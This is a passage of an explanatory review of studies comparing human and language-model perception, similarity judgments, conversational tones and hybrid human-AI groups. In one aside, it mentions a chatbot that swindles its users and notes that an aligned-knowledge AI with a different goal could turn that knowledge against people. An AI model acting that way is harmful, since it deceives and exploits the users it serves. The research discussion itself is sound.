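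A model could achieve a high correlation for pitch merely by rating distant notes as less alike, so the ratings at the octave, which break this pattern, are more informative. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart (12 semitones, or a doubling of frequency) as especially similar, and the models' ratings also rose sharply at exactly 12 semitones. When the researchers applied multidimensional scaling to GPT-3's ratings, the notes formed a spiral that completed one turn per octave, with each note close to the note of the same name an octave above. Psychologists had long known this spiral from human data. The researchers had first averaged the ratings for all pairs with the same interval, which made the spiral somewhat neater but did not create the peak at the octave.

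GPT-3 was trained only on text. It may have learned about the octave from music theory, since GPT-4 referred to octaves and frequency ratios when asked to explain its ratings. This is consistent with the study's main claim that text contains at least this much information about perception. It also means that a model can reproduce a listener's ratings without processing sound in anything like the way a listener does.

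GPT-4, unlike the two older models, was trained on images as well as text. Its advantage over them is more likely to come from better training on text than from the images. Images should have helped most with colour, but GPT-4 gained .15 for colour and .16 for both pitch and taste.

A second experiment tested whether the language of the prompt mattered. Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). The researchers asked 103 British and 51 Russian participants, and the three models in both languages, to name each of 330 colours with a word from a list of 15. They compared the results using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how similarly two people or systems group the colours. It is 1 when the groupings are identical and close to 0 when they match no better than chance.

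GPT-4's colour naming agreed with people's at .59 in English and .54 in Russian, higher than the older models but below the .73 agreement between two groups of English speakers. GPT-4 also greatly overused "turquoise". In Russian, it used *siniy* as the main name for 18 colours and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 among participants. Marjieh and colleagues took the difference between languages as support for the idea that language can reshape perception. A simpler reading is that GPT-4 had learned how Russian speakers use their colour words. The experiment measured only naming, and the model could have named colours differently in the two languages while representing them the same way.

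### Later tests

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, studied which features of a language model make its similarity judgments more human. Their group, at Wisconsin–Madison and Stanford, is independent of Jacoby's. They asked each of 77 freely downloadable models 35,000 questions about 128 everyday objects, such as whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. They used each model's answers to build a map of the objects, then rotated and scaled it to fit a map based on 4.7 million human judgments.

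The best predictor of a good fit was instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Larger models also fitted better, but size did not improve the prediction further once the analysis included the other features. Training on images gave no advantage, in line with the GPT-4 result, and predicted a slightly worse fit in the full analysis, although few of the models had such training. Instruction tuning also makes a model better at answering the question it receives, so its map could look more human because its answers contain fewer mistakes, even if its underlying representations have hardly changed.

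Jacoby and his collaborators have since added brain activity to the comparison. *Comparing brain, human, and machine perceptual similarity of visual images* (Chong, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), a poster from Cornell, Princeton and New York University, uses 100 photographs, which again make 4,950 pairs. For each pair, it compares human ratings, similarities from 573 vision models and 64 language models, and the similarity of the predicted brain responses to the two pictures.

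Human ratings correlated more strongly with activity in later visual regions, which respond to things like faces, places and words, than with activity in early ones, which process simpler features (.36 against .28 on average). Language models showed the same pattern, at .27 and .19, while vision models averaged about .18 in both. Chong and colleagues concluded that people judge the similarity of pictures largely by meaning, and that language models capture this better than vision models do. This agrees with the success of captions in the 2022 study. However, the correlations are modest, and the brain activity was predicted by a statistical model rather than recorded directly for these pairs, so errors in that model affect every comparison with the brain.

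### A common framework

These studies differ in their stimuli, their questions and their statistics, and neuroscientists and engineers have further methods of their own. Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, offer a common way to describe such work. The paper began as the 2023 preprint of the same name and came out in a journal in October 2025. Its framework divides a study into five components, which the pitch experiment illustrates:

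- The data are the 25 tones.
- The systems are the listeners and GPT-4.
- The measurements are their similarity ratings.
- The embeddings are the representations that researchers infer from the measurements, such as a map from multidimensional scaling. This step is optional.
- The alignment function reduces the comparison to a single score, here a correlation.

Studies also differ in their objective. Some measure how well two systems match, some bridge the systems by translating both representations into a shared space, and others try to increase the match by changing one of the systems. Jacoby's similarity studies mostly measure the match.

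The paper has 33 authors. Sucholutsky and Lukas Muttenthaler are joint first authors, and Griffiths is one of four senior authors. The other 27, including Jacoby and Marjieh, are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show how much Jacoby wrote. His influence is easier to see in the paper's examples. It uses the tapping experiment with American and Tsimane participants to illustrate how cognitive scientists measure alignment, and it recommends MCMCP, serial reproduction and GSP for systems whose inner workings are inaccessible.

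The framework also makes weaknesses easier to find. Sucholutsky and colleagues advise presenting stimuli to both systems in formats as similar as possible, but in the pitch experiment people heard tones while GPT-4 received the frequencies as text. They also warn that a narrow set of stimuli can exaggerate alignment. In ordinary photographs, for instance, an object's shape and texture are usually correlated, so a model that relies on texture can appear to agree with people who rely on shape.

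Similarity ratings are behaviour, and two systems can give identical ratings from different representations, just as two sorting programs can put a list in the same order by different steps. Matching ratings are therefore evidence of representational alignment but do not prove it.

### From similar representations to human values

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky, Ho and Griffiths (2023) connect representations to values by analysing inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers the person's goals. Suppose a shopper with a nut allergy avoids every product that contains nuts. A machine without the concept of an allergen might conclude that she dislikes certain brands, and then buy her something dangerous from another brand. Rane and colleagues propose that the machine should infer a person's concepts and values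 together, and report experiments in which people reasoned about others in this way.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested a related idea with numbers. Their argument begins with a robot that steals some sweets and receives a penalty. It should then avoid not only stealing sweets but also whatever its owner considers similar. In their mathematical model, the robot predicts the values of new actions as

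ŷ = K\*ᵀK⁻¹y,

where y holds the scores of the actions it has tried, K the similarities among those actions, and K\* the similarities between them and the new ones. With a single known action, this reduces to multiplying its score by the similarity, if the action's similarity to itself is 1. If stealing sweets scores −2 and the owner considers stealing a toy .9 similar, the prediction should be −1.8. A robot that sees a similarity of only .1 predicts −0.2, which is nearly neutral, and may go on to steal the toy.

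In the experiment, people scored the morality of 50 briefly described actions from 0 to 100. A simple learning program then chose among 25 of the actions for 1,000 rounds, receiving a score close to the human one after each choice. Afterwards it chose among the other 25 without feedback. The researchers repeated this with similarity tables from many language models. Programs with more human-like tables earned higher scores and chose fewer actions rated below 50, both while learning and on the new actions. Results were similar for nine of ten human values, including honesty and fairness. The exception was difficulty, where human-like tables did not significantly help with new actions, perhaps because people differ in what they find hard.

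The language models also differ in general quality, and a better model could improve both the similarity table and the program's results. In a separate simulation, the researchers avoided this problem by corrupting the table by chosen amounts and changing nothing else. Performance fell as the corruption increased, and beyond a certain point the program would have done better without a table. But the researchers had calculated the original table from the morality scores, so it already contained the answers. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that human-like representations help a machine learn values from little feedback.

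They do not show that such representations are necessary. The 2024 revision of the paper calls them "helpful (although not sufficient)", which is weaker than the original claim of necessity. Sucholutsky and colleagues go further, stating that representational alignment is neither a prerequisite for aligned outputs nor a guarantee of them. Rane, Sucholutsky and Griffiths co-wrote both that paper and the one that calls concept alignment a prerequisite. The two positions are compatible if the prerequisite applies only to inferring values from what people do, since a machine could still learn acceptable behaviour another way, such as by imitation. But behaviour that is acceptable in a test may not remain so in new situations, which is one reason to study representations.

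The objection that alignment is not sufficient is more serious for safety. The experiment rewarded the program for moral choices and gave it no other goal. With a different goal, a program could use the same knowledge against people, like the chatbot that swindles its users. Sucholutsky and colleagues add that greater alignment might make it harder to tell an AI's messages from a person's, and that developers would have to decide which people a system should resemble.

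Sucholutsky and Griffiths reported in 2023, after analyzing 491 vision models, that a model's ability to learn a new category from a few examples has a U-shaped relationship with how closely its representations align with those of humans. Models with very high or very low alignment did well, while those in between did worst. Making a poorly aligned model slightly more human-like could therefore make it worse at this kind of learning at first. The highly aligned models also coped better with altered or misleading images.

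Wynn and colleagues suggest that developers might use representational alignment to choose between model designs. That would require a measure that reliably identifies the more human-like model, and Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, found that a common one does not. Researchers often rescale and recombine each model's internal features to fit human judgments, then rank the models by how well they predict further judgments. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human choices of the odd one out among three pictures. They then generated artificial choices from one fitted model at a time and tested how well all 20 predicted them. The model that generated the choices should have predicted them best every time, but it did so less than half the time with 100,000 choices and still less than 80 per cent of the time with 4.2 million.

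Less flexible fitting made the right model easier to identify but lowered the accuracy of all the predictions. This problem affects the network's two main similarity studies less, because the language models in the sensory study gave their ratings directly and the combined methods of 2022 had only one adjustable weight. But those combined methods used the models that had already scored best on the same human ratings, which probably makes their scores slightly too high. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing stimuli on which the candidate models disagree most, since the choice of trials matters at least as much as their number. The method that chose the trivia questions in *Active Inference with People* might also work for choosing these stimuli.

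## The same experiments run on people and language models

In a similarity study, the researcher chooses the stimuli in advance, and often the words for describing them. This can hide a difference between people and a model. If the list leaves out "proud", for example, the researcher won't notice that the two understand pride differently. Huang, van Rijn and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Characterizing Similarities and Divergences in Conversational Tones in Humans and LLMs* by letting the participants produce both the words and the stimuli. They ran the experiment on people, then gave GPT-4 the same instructions.

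### Naming a tone and writing a sentence

A conversational tone is the attitude that a speaker conveys, such as gratitude or irritation. In the experiment, one participant reads a sentence and types a word for its tone. Another participant sees only that word and writes a new sentence in that tone. A third names the tone of the new sentence, and the chain continues. For example, the first participant might read "Thank you for staying so late" and type "grateful". The second might then write "I can't believe you remembered my birthday", which the third might call "surprised".

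Like the slider experiments, the procedure is a Gibbs sampler, but it alternates between a tone t and a sentence s instead of between the dimensions of a stimulus. Readers sample from p(t | s) and writers from p(s | t), so after many steps the chain should approach the joint distribution p(s, t). A tone's frequency in the chain shows how prominent it is in the participants' idea of conversation.

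The human version had 955 participants and 90 chains of 100 steps. Half the steps produced a tone, which gave 4,500 tone labels, and GPT-4 produced the same number in its own chains. Three rating experiments brought the total to 1,339 people.

Huang and colleagues measured the variety of the labels by their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each tone's share of the labels. The entropy was 5.48 bits for the human labels and 3.10 bits for GPT-4's, equivalent to about 45 and 9 equally common tones. "Excited" made up 24.7 per cent of GPT-4's labels but 2.8 per cent of people's. People's most common label, "grateful", made up only 4.0 per cent of theirs. The two sets shared only eight of their 24 most common tones.

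This comparison is between hundreds of people and one model. Different people have different favourite words, so their combined labels would vary even if each person kept repeating the same few. The variety of GPT-4's labels also depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, which Huang and colleagues did not vary. The result is good evidence that repeated calls to GPT-4 cannot stand in for a population, but weaker evidence that its understanding of tone is narrow.

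A second experiment tested that understanding more directly. The researchers selected the 24 most common tones from each set, 40 distinct tones in all, and 80 sentences, half from people and half from GPT-4. They then asked 275 new participants and GPT-4 to rate how strongly the sentences expressed each tone. The human and GPT-4 ratings agreed closely for "joyful", with a correlation of .89 across the sentences, but much less for "apologetic" (.46) and "proud" (.30).

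The overall structure was much more alike. Huang and colleagues treated two tones as similar if they received similar ratings across the sentences, and the resulting human and GPT-4 similarity tables correlated at .81. Much of this agreement probably reflects the division between pleasant and unpleasant tones, which was clear in both tables. Multidimensional scaling showed the same division, but it also placed "proud" closer to neutral for GPT-4 than for people, a difference that the correlation alone does not show.

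The map also showed where one vocabulary made finer distinctions than the other. The human tones "grateful", "joyful" and "happy" were all closest to GPT-4's "pleased", while GPT-4's "irritated", "annoyed" and "disappointed" were all closest to the human "angry". A designer could use such a map to find the word that makes the model produce a requested tone, although Huang and colleagues did not test whether this improves conversations.

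All these results come from one model, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and from participants in the United Kingdom, whose idea of a proper apology may not be shared elsewhere. Newer models may also differ from people in other ways. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) bases its finding on transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, might also have narrowed GPT-4's range of tones, but the tones study did not include a version of the model without it.

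Huang and colleagues suggest that their data could serve as a training signal, for instance in reinforcement learning, to bring a model's tones closer to people's. *Gibbs Sampling with People* warned in 2020 against training systems on such data except to study human stereotypes. Van Rijn, Marjieh and Jacoby worked on both papers. The warning applies less to tone than to faces, because a person whose face looks intelligent may not be, whereas sounding grateful is mostly a matter of listeners hearing gratitude. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that freely written sentences can carry racial and gender stereotypes, and their profanity filter would not catch most of those. A chatbot trained on the data could learn the stereotypes along with the tones.

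### From comparison to interaction

In the tones study, people and GPT-4 had separate chains, so neither could influence the other. More recent experiments put both in the same chain or network. In *Cognition and Networks*, Marjieh describes this as studying how individual behaviour and the surrounding social structure shape each other. The structures that interest him include groups of humans and AI.

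The change of design also changes what counts as a good result. In a similarity study, a model scores lower when it differs from people. In a group, an agent that thinks exactly as the others do adds little. One that thinks differently may supply an idea they lack or mislead them, and measuring each member separately cannot show which will happen.

This line of work now has its own funding. NSF awarded Griffiths at Princeton $400,000, starting in September 2025, for *Infrastructure to Study Human-AI Hybrid Interactions with Behavioral Experiments*, which covers a shared research platform, three case studies and training materials. Jacoby's recent papers on hybrid groups acknowledge a companion award.

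### Searching for a hidden word

Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, used a guessing game in which the score depends on meaning. If the hidden word is "compass", a guess such as "map" should score higher than "banana". The computer compares the embeddings of the two words, and the score is

201.69 × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. The right answer therefore scores 201.69, but players did not know the maximum, so they had a reason to keep looking.

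Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses. At the start of a round, the player saw the best earlier guess and its score. The researchers compared four arrangements, with roughly 200 games in each and 503 human participants altogether:

- A different person played each round.
- One person played all ten rounds alone.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, played every round.
- In a hybrid group, the computer assigned each round at random to a person or to Gemini.

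Participants did not know that some of the guesses might come from an AI.

The best guess in each round averaged 87.8 points for hybrid groups and 65.3 for Gemini alone. Hybrid groups also beat both human arrangements, but the human groups improved sharply around the seventh and eighth rounds and had caught up by the last two. Adding Gemini made the search faster but did not improve the final result.

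Gemini had difficulty because it searched too close to the hint. In one game with the hidden word "compass", its guesses clustered around musical instruments. Li and colleagues used another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, to classify the strategy in every round. It labelled 99 per cent of the rounds in Gemini-only games as searching near the hint. People searched near the hint mainly when it had a high score, and farther from it when it had a low one.

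The variety of guesses fits this account. The share of different words within a game was .86 for people playing alone, .58 for hybrid groups and .37 for Gemini alone. The figure for solitary players is high partly because they remember which words they have tried, while a newcomer sees only the best one. But lack of memory was not Gemini's main problem, because its scores did not improve when it received the full history of guesses. Raising the temperature did not help either.

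People in hybrid groups used more varied words than people in human-only groups, but they did not score significantly better individually. Gemini scored much better in hybrid groups than it did alone. The hybrid groups' advantage over human groups must have come mostly from Gemini's rounds. Li and colleagues describe this as humans and AI adapting to each other. Gemini's improvement can be explained more simply. People found better starting points, and Gemini's same habit of searching nearby then led to higher scores.

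To test whether any mixture of different players would have this effect, the researchers also combined Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The pair averaged 72.8, better than either model alone but well below the human–AI groups. Combining different searchers evidently accounts for some of the benefit, but people contributed something that GPT-5.1 did not. Both models date from 2025, and a newer one might search more widely without human help.

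### When mixing makes things worse

The advantage of hybrid groups did not carry over to a drawing task. *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) studied "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program in ordinary language and an AI writes it. The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal using code that draws shapes. In each of 15 rounds, a selector chose the better of the last two drawings and an instructor said what to change. GPT-5 always wrote the code, but people or an AI could fill the other two roles. The project had 737 human participants, some of whom rated how closely the drawings matched the originals.

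People and GPT-5 did equally well in the first round. After that, drawings directed by people improved, while those directed by GPT-5 got worse. GPT-5's instructions averaged 755 words, compared with 18 for people's, and described the animal in detail instead of identifying what was wrong with the drawing. Limiting them to 10, 20 or 30 words did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also failed to improve the drawings over the rounds, although Claude finished closer to the human level.

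When the computer assigned rounds to people and GPT-5 at random, the final ratings fell as the AI's share rose. They averaged about 2.7 for people alone, and 2.23, 2.02 and 1.85 when people took 75, 50 and 25 per cent of the rounds. In the word game, a bad guess did no lasting harm because only the best guess passed to the next player. Here a selector could also go back to the previous drawing, but that was evidently not enough protection when an AI often did the selecting.

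Dividing the work by role worked better. When people gave the instructions and GPT-5 selected, the average was 2.88, not significantly different from people alone. The average was 2.27 when the roles were reversed. Hu and colleagues conclude that people should set the direction and can leave much of the evaluation to AI.

Another of their results suggests caution about that advice. When GPT-5 rated the drawings in place of people, its ratings showed almost no overall difference between those made under human and AI direction, and in the early rounds they favored the AI-directed ones. An AI selector may work well when a person proposes the changes, most of which are sensible, but judge AI proposals poorly. When GPT-5 gave the instructions, replacing the AI selector with a person made a large difference. This matters for plans to have AI systems check one another's work, though those plans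 involve tasks very different from drawing animals.

### Stories in a network

Unlike the word game and the drawing task, creative writing has no target that a group can get closer to or further from. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) arranged participants in a five-by-five grid. In each of 25 rounds, participants chose one of the stories from neighbouring positions and rewrote it creatively, and their neighbours received the new version in the next round. Every network began with the same short story about a man called John who cannot find his key because his cat is playing with it.

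The researchers compared a network of people, a network of GPT-4o agents and a hybrid of the two. The study involved 879 human writers, and other people rated the stories for creativity from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o's stories averaged 3.57, the human network's 2.48 and the hybrid's 2.33. The researchers also measured diversity by how few words the stories had in common. Diversity in the GPT-4o network started high but fell as the stories converged on dreams and outer space. The human network's stories kept John, the cat and the keys. The hybrid's stories started with little diversity but steadily gained it, and were the most diverse by the end.

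The hybrid network ended with the most diverse stories but received the lowest average rating for creativity. Its lead in diversity also comes from only one network, because 25 positions and 25 rounds require 625 stories, the same as the number of people in the human condition and of model calls in the GPT-4o condition. The stories in a network descend from one another, so they are not independent observations. Shiiku and colleagues describe the hybrid network as half human, but their figures of 254 people and 371 remaining model calls suggest that people wrote about 41 per cent of the stories.

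### Opinions about red meat

In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of grid to study disagreement over whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. At the start, statements that it does filled the upper part of the grid, and statements that it does not filled the lower part. Over eight rounds, each participant read the statements from neighbouring positions and the previous one from their own, chose the one the group would most likely accept, and revised it with the same aim. The AI participant was Grok-4-Fast, which the researchers chose because Grok operates on the social network X. The human network had 200 people and the hybrid network had 100.

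Claude 3.7 Sonnet coded each statement, z, as 1 if it supported the claim, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral or gave both sides. Polarisation was the variance of these codes,

P = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)²,

where z̄ is their average. With 14 statements in favour and 11 against, as in one starting arrangement, P is about .99. If everyone takes the same position, it is zero. A second measure was the correlation between each position's code and the average code of its neighbours.

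| Network | Runs | Final polarisation | Final neighbour correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | .45 | .13 |
| Grok only | 21 | .36 on average | .33 on average |
| People and Grok | 1 | .20 | .61 |

Gaubert and colleagues suggest that AI agents may have acted as mediators between the two sides, but they stress that the findings are preliminary, and their own data support that caution. In a further 21 runs, they asked Grok for its own opinion instead of the group's likely view, and final polarisation rose from .36 to .57. The reported effect size implies that runs with the same instructions typically differed from their average by about .3. If networks containing people vary as much, a gap of .25 between two single runs could easily be due to chance.

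Low polarisation also doesn't show that a compromise was fair, because the variance falls whether two sides meet in the middle or one of them disappears. In the hybrid network, statements against the claim disappeared altogether, leaving only supportive and neutral ones. A high correlation between neighbours is similarly ambiguous, because it can mean that like-minded statements have formed separate clusters. Participants had to predict what the group would accept, so the experiment measured how they drafted a consensus, not whether anyone changed their mind.

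The effect of Grok's instructions is the best-supported result because it rests on 42 runs. Gaubert and colleagues point out that, in practice, a company that places an AI agent on a social network could unintentionally shift the course of public discussion through the wording of a prompt.

### Jacoby on the risks of AI

Jacoby does not appear to have made any public statement in his own name on AI safety, risk or governance. The closest is *Using LLMs to Advance the Cognitive Science of Collectives* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2025), a commentary he wrote with four others in *Nature Computational Science*. It discusses what could go wrong when researchers use language models to study groups.

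One concern in the commentary is that models produce a narrower range of responses than real populations, as GPT-4 did with tones. This is a bigger problem in research on groups than in research on individuals, because a group's behavior depends on how its members differ. Models also tend to reflect the dominant cultures in their training data, so a simulated discussion might misrepresent how people elsewhere argue or reach agreement. Companies withdraw old models, which can make an experiment impossible to repeat, so the commentary advises researchers to design studies in which one model can be replaced with another.

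The commentary also states that models need to be well aligned with human representations and behaviour to serve as participants. This alignment is essential when a model stands in for a person, but less clearly necessary in a hybrid group, where the model takes part as an AI and its differences from people are part of what the experiment studies.
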